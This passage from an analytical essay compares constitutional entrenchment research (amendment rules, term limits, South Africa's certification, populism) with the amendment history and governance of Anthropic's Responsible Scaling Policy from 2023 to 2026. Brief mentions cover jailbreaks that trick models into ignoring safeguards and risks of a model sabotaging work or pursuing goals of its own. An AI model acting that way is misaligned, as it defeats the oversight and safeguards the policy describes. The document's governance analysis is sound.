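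Versteeg and colleagues found that four of the six leaders who relied on a controllable successor failed. Vladimir Putin was unusually successful in Russia, where he handed the presidency to Dmitry Medvedev, continued to hold real power and later took the office back. A temporary exit is still a risk, especially when the departing president controls the party and the security services, but it puts someone else in the office, and that person may decide to keep it.

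## How often entrenchment holds across many countries

Scholars study Hungary, Poland and Bolivia because constitutional protection failed there. These cases show how a government can evade an entrenched rule, but not how often governments succeed. Statisticians call this problem selection on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome one wants to explain.

Suppose 100 countries entrench the independence of their courts. Ten later elect a government that tries to capture the courts, and two of those governments succeed. Someone who studies only those two countries will see only failure, although the rule failed in just 20 percent of the attempts and 2 percent of the countries. Even 20 percent may be too high. If another 20 governments wanted to capture the courts but gave up because the rule looked too strong, it failed against only two of 30 hostile governments, or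 about 7 percent.

The count of attempts to evade presidential term limits avoids part of this problem, because it includes presidents who left on time. Other studies of many countries measure how long constitutions last, how often politicians amend them, whether governments keep the promises in them, or whether democracy survives. None of these is quite a measure of whether an entrenched rule held.

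### How long constitutions last

In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) introduced a large dataset on when countries adopted and replaced their constitutions and what the texts contained. They found that the mean lifespan since 1789 was 17 years. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, reports that only half of constitutions last more than 19 years. In an interview, Leviton's *Made to Be Broken*, the constitutional scholar Richard Albert says that constitutions last longer in democracies, where the average is 43 years.

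Elkins and his colleagues used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study patients, to estimate the risk that a constitution still in force will end in a given year, and how that risk changes with events and with the constitution's design. Wars and other crises made replacement more likely, and the researchers also treat ambitious executives as a principal threat. An inclusive adoption process, a specific text and a flexible amendment procedure helped constitutions survive.

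A country that can update its constitution has less reason to replace it, so making a constitution hard to amend may not protect it. Ginsburg and Melton's best example is Norway, whose 1814 constitution was one of only 14 out of about 900 to have lasted 100 years. According to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), they think its best feature is that it is easy to change.

Lifespan is a poor measure of whether protection worked, though. Poland's 1997 constitution counts as lasting because it stayed in force throughout the capture of the court that interprets it, and South Africa's apartheid constitution counts as one that failed to last because the country replaced it.

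### Whether the amendment rule matters

Ginsburg and Melton later doubted that the formal rule had much effect on how often countries amend their constitutions. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), they argued that a better predictor was "amendment culture", a society's shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable, whatever the particular proposal. Two countries might both require a two-thirds vote, but politicians might treat the constitution as nearly sacred in one and much like ordinary legislation in the other.

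They had no survey data on these attitudes for most countries, so they used how often each country had amended its previous constitution. In an analysis of 790 past and present constitutions, this rate predicted amendment of the current constitution better than the formal rules did. The measures of the formal rules were never statistically significant, and some had effects in the unexpected direction.

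Critics have objected more to how culture is measured than to the idea that it matters. Contiades and Fotiadou (2016), in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, argue that the measure reduces a country's history and attitudes to one number and applies the same number to democracies and dictatorships. They also think the influence runs both ways, since frequent amendment can make people more relaxed about amending. Countries often keep much the same amendment rule when they replace a constitution, so a low amendment rate under both texts could be the effect of the rule rather than culture. Tarabar and Young (2020), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, added survey-based measures of national culture and found that Ginsburg and Melton's proxy was then no longer a robust predictor.

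In *Changing the Rules* (2025), George Tsebelis, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, disputes the conclusion itself. He argues that a strict amendment rule makes major amendments rare, while a loose rule allows them but doesn't ensure they happen often, because politicians may be content with the text they have.

A standard regression tests for a change in the average, but if Tsebelis is right, the variation between countries should also shrink as amendment rules get stricter, so a different test is appropriate. He scored the amendment rules of 103 democracies by combining the number of bodies that must agree, the majorities they need, and any delays and alternative procedures. He also asked experts on each country to classify its amendments as fundamental, significant or insignificant.

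The results fit his prediction. For fundamental amendments, the estimated average is

rate = 0.089 − 0.057 × rigidity,

where the rate is the share of a country's democratic years in which it passed such an amendment. As the rigidity score rises from 0.5 to 1.0, the expected rate falls from about one year in 17 to one year in 31. The typical distance of countries from that average shrinks to about a quarter of its former size.

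Constitutional rigidity is hard to measure because drafters can combine supermajorities and extra approvers in many ways. To amend the constitution, Bulgaria requires a three-quarters vote in a single chamber, while Denmark requires simple majorities in three separate votes or bodies. Tsebelis's index has a correlation of only 0.09 with Ginsburg and Melton's across the 66 countries both cover, so part of their disagreement is about which constitutions are hard to amend.

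Tsebelis has the better evidence on major amendments in democracies, because he separates them from trivial ones and tests for the pattern his theory predicts. But he studied only constitutions still in force in 2013, so his sample omits Hungary's previous constitution and the amendments Fidesz made to it in 2010 before replacing it. If rigid constitutions are more likely to be replaced, as Elkins and his colleagues' work suggests, leaving out replaced constitutions makes rigidity look safer than it is. Landau and Dixon argue that restrictions on amendment can give politicians an incentive to replace the constitution instead, if replacement is not restricted too.

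### Promises and practice

A government can also leave a constitution unamended and ignore it. In *Sham Constitutions* (2013), the legal scholars David Law and Mila Versteeg compared the rights that national constitutions promise with measures of how governments behave. They called a constitution a sham if it promised many rights and the country respected few of them. By this definition, a repressive dictatorship whose constitution promises few rights does not have a sham constitution.

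Their comparison is useful because it can detect non-application, which studies of amendment and lifespan cannot. But it doesn't show whether constitutional promises make governments behave better or worse. A repressive government may add rights to its constitution to improve its reputation, while a government with a good record may see no need to add them.

In *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), Adam Chilton and Versteeg tested whether particular rights had effects, using statistical comparisons of countries around the world, survey experiments in Turkey and the United States, and case studies of Colombia, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and Tunisia. They found that where the constitution guaranteed rights that people exercise through organisations, such as the rights to form unions and political parties and to practise religion, governments were more likely to respect them. They found no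 such general pattern for rights that people exercise individually, including free speech and freedom from torture.

Their explanation is that organisations are better than individuals at imposing consequences on governments that violate rights. A union already has members, money and leaders when a government tries to ban it. It can pay for a lawsuit or call a strike, and it has reason to do so because its existence is at stake. People whom the police have tortured may not know one another, and each may be too frightened or too poor to act. Because everyone would benefit from stopping torture, each person also has a reason to leave the risk to somebody else.

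Chilton and Versteeg stress a limit to this finding by comparing constitutional rights to speed bumps, which slow repression but don't stop a determined government. Such a government can also attack the organisation first, by arresting its leaders or setting up a loyal rival. The statistics may partly reflect the strength of organisations that existed before the constitution, since a powerful union movement can both win a constitutional right and defend itself without one.

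### How often populists destroy democracy

In *The Populist Threat to Democracy*, political scientist Kurt Weyland (2024) thinks scholars became too pessimistic about democracy after Donald Trump's election in 2016. He complains that they examined how democracies die without asking how often. He defines populism as personal leadership based on direct support from a large, loosely organised following. Such leaders are a hard test for entrenched rules because they tend to see checks on their power as obstacles.

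The broad statistical studies Weyland cites found that populist leaders did substantial damage to democracy in about a third of cases and destroyed it in about a quarter. His own earlier study found that six of 30 populist governments in Latin America and Europe, or 20 percent, destroyed democracy. Six cases are few for estimating a rate. If the 30 governments were a random sample of a larger group, the usual 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 8 to 39 percent.

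He then scored 40 cases to find what separated the democracies that fell from the rest. In a chapter on constraints and opportunities, he concludes that democracy fell only when two conditions coincided. One was institutional weakness, such as frequent political upheaval, a habit of letting presidents break the rules, or a parliamentary system with few checks on the majority. The other was an unusual chance to win overwhelming support, either through a revenue windfall that the leader could spend on voters or through a severe crisis that the leader solved.

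Peru's democracy was only ten years old when Alberto Fujimori won the presidency in 1990, and the country was suffering from hyperinflation and a guerrilla war. Fujimori brought inflation down, closed Congress with the army's support in 1992, and became more popular when the police captured the guerrillas' leader later that year.

Weyland's theory may rely too much on hindsight, because it is easiest to tell that a crisis was solvable after somebody has solved it. His evidence against alarm over every populist government is stronger, since most of those he studied did not destroy democracy.

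But democracy can survive while an entrenched rule fails. Poland's ruling party captured the Constitutional Tribunal and still lost an election in 2023. Anyone designing a rule to protect a court would count the capture as a failure, even if Polish democracy survived.

Studies of democracy also depend on indices that can miss the erosion of democracy by legal means. In 2018, eight years after Fidesz began rewriting Hungary's constitution, the country still had the top score on Polity, the index Tsebelis used to choose which democracies to study.

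*When Autocratization Is Reversed* (2025), by Marina Nord and colleagues, examines how often countries recover from democratic decline. It uses data from V-Dem, a project that asks country experts to rate democratic institutions, and identifies 102 "U-turns" between 1900 and 2023, in which a country became less democratic and then soon became more democratic again. About half of all declines turned into U-turns, as did 73 percent of those in the last 30 years. Nine in ten U-turns brought democracy back to its previous level or higher.

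In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025), Matías Bianchi, Nic Cheeseman and Jennifer Cyr dispute the optimistic reading. They followed recent recoveries for longer and found that most did not last. The two findings are compatible, because a country can regain its old score and then lose it again. The second finding is more worrying for entrenchment, because a new government may restore a court's independence but leave the next government just as able to take it away.

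Hungary in 2026 is a difficult case for both sides. Weyland listed Orbán among the leaders who strangled democracy by legal means, but voters removed him and the new majority undid much of his constitution within months. That recovery is too recent to count as lasting, and it depended on the same two-thirds rule that Orbán used in 2010.

### Why the comparisons cannot settle the question

The main weakness of all this evidence is that countries choose their own amendment rules. Parties that distrust one another may demand a three-quarters majority for any change when they write a constitution, and the same distrust may keep them from agreeing on amendments later. The country would then have a strict rule and few amendments, even if a simple majority requirement would have produced almost as few.

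The bias can also work in the opposite direction. A country that has just escaped a dictatorship may entrench its rules heavily because it fears another one. If a new strongman does appear, strict rules will seem to go together with democratic collapse, even though the danger existed before the rules and the rules may have delayed the collapse.

Researchers try to reduce this problem by comparing similar countries or by controlling for wealth, ethnic divisions and political history. Tsebelis limits his sample to democracies partly for this reason. But nobody assigns amendment rules at random, and countries seldom change them without changing much else. The statistics are therefore better evidence of broad patterns than of what would happen if a particular country raised its threshold from two-thirds to three-quarters.

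Contiades and Fotiadou show that local politics can greatly affect how hard a constitution is to change. Greece requires a general election between the two parliamentary stages of an amendment, which should give voters a say, but Greeks vote on parties and candidates, and the amendment hardly features in the campaign. Britain has no entrenched constitutional text, yet political self-restraint makes some changes difficult.

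### Article V and displacement

The United States has one of the strictest amendment rules. Article V of its constitution normally requires two-thirds of each house of Congress to propose an amendment and three-quarters of the states, now 38 of 50, to ratify it. Among 106 democracies, Pew Research Center's *Hardest and easiest national constitutions to amend* ranks only Micronesia's constitution as harder to amend. Albert argues in *The Constructive Unamendability of the U.S. Constitution* that the US constitution has become unamendable in practice because polarisation and popular reverence for it add to the formal obstacles.

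American constitutional law has kept changing anyway, mostly through court rulings and political practice. Scholars call it displacement when people who can't change the text look for another way to change its effect.

Child labour is a clear example. The Supreme Court struck down federal laws against it in 1918 and 1922, so Congress proposed an amendment in 1924 that would have allowed such laws, but too few states ratified it. Congress passed a new law restricting child labour in 1938. The Court, which by then had mostly new judges, upheld that law in 1941 and abandoned its earlier view. The country got roughly what the amendment would have given it without amending the Constitution.

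Something similar happened with sex equality. Congress proposed the Equal Rights Amendment in 1972, but only 35 states had ratified it by the deadline. Meanwhile, the Supreme Court used the equal protection guarantee adopted in 1868 to strike down many laws that treated men and women differently. The legal scholar David Strauss has even written of "the irrelevance of constitutional amendments".

He overstates it, because judges can reinterpret a phrase like "equal protection" more easily than a number, and no court has given large states more senators than small ones. Displacement is most likely where the words are vague and an institution has authority to interpret them. It can also affect ordinary statutes. *Interpreting an Unamendable Text* (2018) gives American examples, including the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, that people widely assume Congress will not amend.

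Displacement can keep an old text workable, but it also moves decisions away from the people whose consent the amendment rule requires. Changing a court's majority takes fewer votes than getting 38 states to ratify an amendment. Displacement also makes each judicial appointment matter more, which helps explain why Senate Republicans were so determined to block Merrick Garland's nomination. If an AI developer made its safety framework almost impossible to amend, its managers might argue over who gets to define "dangerous capability".

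It is less certain that strict rules generally cause more informal change. Contiades and Fotiadou consider the link unclear, and courts in Nicaragua and Bolivia reinterpreted term limits even though the presidents' parties had lawful ways to seek an amendment. Those presidents lacked the votes or had lost a referendum, so a rule can push people towards the courts if it blocks a change when they want it, even if it is not nearly unamendable.

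Some drafters have given up on strong entrenchment. *Constitutions Unentrenched* (Versteeg and Zackin, 2016) describes constitution-makers who wrote long, detailed texts and updated them often, to leave less discretion to judges and officials. However, a majority that can update a detailed rule can also delete it.

### South Africa, 1993 to 1996

South Africa constrained how a constitution was replaced, which Hungary's four-fifths clause failed to do. In 1993 the white minority government, the African National Congress (ANC) and other parties were negotiating the end of apartheid. The government wanted guarantees before it gave up power, while the ANC insisted that only an elected body could write the final constitution.

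They agreed that an interim constitution would govern the country while an elected Constitutional Assembly wrote the permanent one. The permanent constitution had to comply with a list of principles, eventually 34, on matters such as fundamental rights, independent courts and powers for the provinces. It could not take effect until a new Constitutional Court had certified that it complied.

The drafters also protected these requirements from repeal, a protection that Hungary's four-fifths clause lacked. Section 74 of the interim constitution prohibited amending the principles, the certification requirement or Section 74 itself.

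The ANC won South Africa's first democratic election in April 1994 with almost 63 percent of the vote. It held 312 of the Constitutional Assembly's 490 seats, 15 short of the two-thirds it needed to adopt a constitution alone. A fallback procedure would have let a bare majority approve a text and put it to a referendum, where it would have needed 60 percent. The ANC might have won that vote, but the Constitutional Court would still have had to approve the text.

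On 8 May 1996, the Assembly adopted a constitution by 421 votes to 2, with ten abstentions. In September the court refused to certify it. The judges accepted most of the text but found that it breached the principles in several ways. It gave the provinces substantially less power than they already had, and it did too little to protect the independence of watchdogs such as the auditor-general. Its amendment rule was also too weak because it lacked the special procedures that the principles required in addition to special majorities, and it gave the bill of rights no extra protection.

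The Assembly revised the text in October, and the court certified it on 4 December. Changing the bill of rights now requires two-thirds of the National Assembly and the support of six of the nine provinces in the second chamber. Parliament also needs a two-thirds vote to remove the auditor-general.

The court had rejected a text that only two members of the Assembly had voted against, and the politicians obeyed within weeks. President Nelson Mandela, the ANC's leader, had appointed the judges, but they did not treat this as a reason to approve his party's text. He had chosen most of them from lists or groups prescribed by the interim constitution.

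South Africa was still a fairly easy test. The court's objections left the ANC's main aims intact and were easy to fix, and the ANC expected to govern under the new constitution for years. It also had strong reasons to reassure its opponents, who still had great influence in business, the civil service and the army. Landau and Dixon note that drafters also tried limits on replacement in Bolivia and Venezuela, with more mixed results. The same 34 principles might have done little to restrain Chávez, who refused to accept the existing procedure.

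### When entrenchment has held

South Africa's rules required consent from people the largest party did not control. The same was true in Colombia in 2010, where the court blocked a third term for a very popular president who had not chosen most of its judges. In Poland, the ruling party needed its rivals' support to amend the constitution, and it never amended it. A high threshold protects much less if one party can reach it alone, as in Hungary.

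Rules have also lasted better when someone had both a reason and the means to defend them. This condition has the widest statistical support, from Chilton and Versteeg's work on unions, parties and religious groups. It also fits the term-limit cases, where protesters and rivals within the president's own party defeated far more amendments than judges did.

Timing can matter as much as design. South Africa's parties agreed on the principles before an election had shown exactly how strong each was, and the court enforced those principles within three years, while the bargain still suited both sides. Weyland's evidence suggests that the greatest danger comes later, when a leader has just solved a crisis or has a windfall to spend. In his account, such a leader can destroy democracy only where institutions are already weak, and democracy usually survived because the two conditions seldom coincided.

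The entrenched text also needs a usable procedure for change. Elkins and his colleagues found that flexibility helps constitutions survive, while Tsebelis found that strict amendment rules keep major amendments rare. Drafters can get some of both benefits by protecting a few provisions heavily and leaving the rest easier to amend. South Africa's 1996 constitution does this. Amending its founding values requires the support of three-quarters of the National Assembly and six provinces, but parliament can change many of the more technical provisions with two-thirds of the Assembly alone.

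## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Unlike South Africa's constitution, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has one amendment rule for everything in it, from the definition of a dangerous capability to the number of employees who may read a report. Anthropic revised the policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026.

In the early versions of the policy, Anthropic promised to wait if the required safeguards were not ready, whatever its competitors did. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic tested its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A model that crossed a threshold needed the safeguards of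 a higher AI Safety Level, or ASL. The ASL-3 standard, for example, includes security measures to prevent theft of the model and deployment measures to prevent misuse.

### Who can change the policy

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board must then approve them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and list the differences in a changelog.

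| Participant | Part in a change | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | proposes it | the board |
| RSO | proposes it | Anthropic, from its staff |
| Board of seven | approves it | the trust elects four directors, and the co-founders' special share normally decides the other three |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | gives its view | the existing trustees |

The board has to consult the trustees about a change, but the trustees cannot veto it. They can remove the four directors they elect, as Stokel-Walker explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026), so they could threaten to replace any of them who votes for a change the trustees oppose. This power is blunt, because a trustee who thinks a new footnote goes too far has to decide whether it is worth dismissing a director over.

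The rule requires no supermajority or waiting period, so an ordinary board majority could adopt and publish a weaker policy on the same day, provided it had consulted the trustees.

The policy gives the trustees two vetoes. They must approve any outside experts Anthropic chooses to review its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. They and the board must also both approve a Risk Report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. But the board could delete both vetoes from the policy after only consulting the trustees, a weakness they share with Hungary's four-fifths clause.

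The RSO also makes the "judgment calls on policy interpretation", approves decisions about training and releasing models, and receives reports of violations. An employee therefore performs many of the functions of a constitutional court. Staff can send a report about the RSO to a board member, and Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review, which covers whether it followed its own procedures but not whether its decisions were right.

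The trust's majority on the board is recent. It has had the right to elect a fourth director since February 2026 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), but it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, only on 14 April (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Directors chosen by the trust therefore seem to have held at most three of the seven seats when version 3.0 took effect on 24 February.

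The trust's majority did not last long either. One of its four directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the seat was still empty in early October, according to a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong (loops 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trust had lost its majority through a vacancy, without anyone capturing the board.

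### Looser tests and a narrower standard

Version 2.0 (October 2024) kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but loosened many of the rules that made that promise precise.

| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | specified in advance | a reasoned case that the model is far enough from each threshold | fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious |
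| Interval between full assessments | three months | six months | frequent deadlines left less time for thorough testing |
| Test methods | set figures, such as a sixfold safety buffer | general requirements and informal estimates | the science could not support a precise buffer |
| Ability to replicate autonomously | triggered stricter safeguards | triggers more testing and faster preparation | at the level first chosen, it did not call for ASL-3 |
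| ASL-3 safeguards | detailed measures | outcomes to achieve | measures can adapt as knowledge improves |

All of these are amendments, and most give Anthropic's staff more discretion. Under the new approach to tests, the board also no longer had to approve evaluations in advance, a requirement Anthropic considered impractical because its best tests changed so often. Other parts of version 2.0 were stricter. It added a threshold for models that can greatly speed up AI research, required written reports on capabilities and safeguards, and brought internal critics and outside experts into the assessments.

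Anthropic had also broken some of the old rules. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) lists four lapses under version 1.0. Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days late and changed a specified test without updating the policy, although it says the text was ambiguous about whether an update was required. Some evaluations left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and those in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance.

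These were small failures to follow the policy, and Anthropic changed the text on three of the four points instead of simply promising to comply. After missing a three-month deadline by three days, it extended the deadline to six months. The stated reason is plausible, since a rushed evaluation can be worse than a late one, and a company acting in bad faith could have kept quiet about the lapses. But if a developer relaxes a rule whenever it fails to follow it, outsiders can learn little from the rule about what the developer will do next time.

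In version 2.1, of March 2025, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the evaluations for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It now promised only to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, reasoning that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. Anthropic disclosed in the changelog that it had decided not to keep the old commitment, but mentioned only the new one on its updates page, which more people probably read.

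The old duty required Anthropic to write the next test before it had a model that might fail. Without that requirement, staff are more likely to set a threshold when a finished product depends on the result. The same version also tightened the policy in one respect, by adding a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme.

In May 2025, version 2.2 amended one footnote. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees working for a foreign government, from the insiders it had to protect against. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It took effect on 14 May, and Anthropic activated ASL-3 eight days later, when it released Claude Opus 4.

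Anthropic argued that the main weapons danger came from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. It considered this more likely to happen through jailbreaks, which trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, than through theft. Few employees could steal a model anyway. The argument about probabilities is reasonable, but a thief with a copy would not have to get past Anthropic's safeguards and could pass the model on to others.

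The timing of the change need not be suspicious, since engineers often discover which requirements make sense only when they have to meet them. But it also allows a less generous explanation, because Anthropic became compliant with the standard just after making it easier to meet. Anthropic formally amended the policy, but the effect was close to reinterpretation because "ASL-3 security" kept its name while covering fewer threats.

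### Version 3.0 and the promise to pause

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to show that it had dealt with the most immediate risks of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on sabotage risks anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than the previous one.

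Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The old policy had committed Anthropic to keeping the risks from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. In the new policy, the stronger safeguards became recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

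This fits the replacement route, because Anthropic wrote a new text around a different central promise. Unlike Hugo Chávez, Anthropic did not have to get around an amendment rule, since its policy sets no higher threshold for a full rewrite than for a minor correction.

Anthropic's reason is that the total danger from AI depends on every leading developer, which makes reducing it a collective action problem. If one company stops to build safeguards and the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped may no longer be able to do useful safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

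How much Anthropic still promises depends on the capability, and it promises least where the danger is greatest:

- For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic says it will keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them. It expects to meet its own recommendations for the industry.
- For models that could help expert teams make new and far worse weapons, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across more uses. It recommends that the industry meet a higher standard, strong enough to resist well-resourced attackers.
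- For models that could automate the work of top research teams, it promises research projects, monitoring and published reports, but no particular level of safety.

An appendix preserves part of the promise to pause. Under the wording in version 3.4, Anthropic will delay developing and deploying a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead, with no competitor about to develop such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can already make that argument, Anthropic will wait until it at least matches their safety measures.

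Neither commitment applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is the situation that originally worried Anthropic. Anthropic also decides whether the conditions hold, and it admits that it will often lack the information to be sure. A third commitment, to adopt a competitor's better safeguard if it costs no more, requires no delay.

### The argument over version 3.0

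On the day the new version was released, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "hard commitments". But he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did to resist the Sirens.

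Karnofsky is right about the text. The board can satisfy the amendment rule by itself, which makes it weak entrenchment, and nobody had to break or bend the rule to produce version 3.0. For the comparison with constitutions, this means that the end of the pause commitment is poor evidence that strong entrenchment fails, since Anthropic had never used it.

The defence is a less convincing answer to people who relied on the policy. Someone deciding whether to work at Anthropic, or whether to support regulation, would have wanted to know what the company was likely to do under pressure. If the promise held only until competitors made it hard to keep, it offered little reassurance about a competitive race. The warnings were also less prominent than the promise.

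In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomed the new Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, as gains in transparency, but noted that both still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. On balance, GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not follow in practice. It also worried that other developers would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

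That worry exposes a gap in Anthropic's argument. The company treats its competitors' behaviour as a reason to change its promise, but the promise may also affect how competitors behave. GovAI notes that Anthropic was the first company to publish this kind of policy. If other companies adopted safety policies partly because Anthropic had, they might also follow its example in weakening them. Anthropic would then have increased the danger it was adapting to, although nobody can measure by how much.

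The new promises in the roadmap are much softer. Anthropic calls its goals public targets rather than "hard commitments" and says it will openly grade its progress. It will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it cannot meet it. Version 1.0 might have benefited from a similar promise. By April 2026, Anthropic had completed two of the first goals: launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. It had also replaced the security goal with more detailed ones.

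Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies, is more critical. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he concludes that the company's documents for investors greatly understate both the danger from AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also finds that its plans for "Pacing the Frontier" depend on competitors, as version 3.0 does. By his reading, Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company whatever its competitors do, but will take the other steps only if the whole industry does.

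Part of this criticism concerns tone, and share prospectuses tend to be cautious and conventional. His point about dependence on competitors is more serious because the policy supports it. GovAI's preference for honesty is reasonable, but a company can be honest about a weak commitment and still leave the public less protected than before.

### Later changes to the thresholds

Anthropic revised version 3.0 four times in less than five months. The threshold for automated AI research was the hardest provision to write. It determines when the two pause commitments can apply and when Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report whose public version omits important information. If the threshold becomes harder to cross, all these duties start later.

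In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive. In version 3.1, of April 2026, Anthropic chose the first meaning, which is harder to satisfy because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress. Anthropic said on its updates page that the revision did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to reflect what it had meant all along.

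Version 3.4, of July 2026, set out two ways to cross the threshold. Either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or progress had at least doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. In Anthropic's example, computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, normally grows ninefold in a year. Progress at double speed would fit two years of that growth into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

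The revision also specified that AI tools do not count as doubling the pace of progress if they only keep it from slowing. Suppose progress would have fallen from 100 units a year to 50 without AI, but AI tools keep it at 100. Progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that progress in such a case may continue at the same rate, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of a dramatic acceleration.

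That is a defensible reading of the threshold's purpose, and Anthropic admits that the threshold has proved difficult to define. But both revisions excluded cases that were arguably covered before. They were formally amendments but functioned as reinterpretations, since Anthropic presented them largely as clarifications of its original intent. Publishing them was much better than letting the RSO settle the question privately, because outsiders can at least compare the versions.

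Version 3.1 also stated that Anthropic may pause in situations the appendix does not cover. This statement fits none of the erosion routes, but it adds little protection because any company is already free to delay its own product.

Version 3.2, of late April 2026, strengthened oversight. It gave the trustees the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, as well as a right to regular briefings. A reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and sees a nearly unredacted report. The reviewer may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information, but cannot stop a release.

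Version 3.3, of May 2026, made the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons harder to meet in one way and easier in another. The old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors such as expert-backed teams. A model now has to be able to substitute for the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists. But the weapon now only has to threaten damage comparable to that of COVID-19, rather than far beyond it. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the threat it was concerned about. Whether the threshold became looser overall depends on which condition a dangerous model would meet first.

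Version 3.4 made a similar trade over access to information. Anthropic used to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. It now has to share them with only 200 employees, and the rest receive a version with minimal cuts. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some details. It also has to disclose each removal from the public version. Sharing the complete reports with 200 people still makes a cover-up difficult, although Anthropic chooses who they are.

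### The trust after the share offering

None of these changes altered the trust's right to elect directors, which comes from Anthropic's corporate charter. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares, Class T, that lets them elect some of the board. Anthropic planned for that right to grow in stages.

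The original design also let a large enough supermajority of shareholders amend the trust's terms without the trustees' consent, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The required share would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. This was meant as a failsafe in case the trustees misused their power, but it also gave shareholders, whom the trustees were supposed to restrain, a lawful way to weaken the trustees.

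The charter seemed to offer firmer protection. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an earlier charter prevented the company from disempowering the trust while the Class T shares existed, and only the trustees could agree to convert those shares. The post on Anthropic's corporate structure reached a similar conclusion about the charter in force before the offering. Its pseudonymous author inferred that any way to override the trustees must be in the separate trust agreement, which was not public at the time.

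Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for investors in October, keeps the trust's right to elect and remove a majority of the board. It also gives the seven co-founders a single new share, Class F, with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Neither the trust's holding nor the Class F share carries any claim on profits.

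The trust therefore kept its four seats, while the founders gained more control over the other three. Before the offering, investors with preferred shares elected one of those three directors separately. Now the founders can use their share to decide all three, however many shares the public buys. Zinner adds that electing one of the trust's four directors requires an additional approval, so the trustees may not be completely free to choose a majority of the board.

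The founders' power can expire, but the trust's has no end date. The Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, an arrangement that companies have used to slow hostile takeovers. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point.

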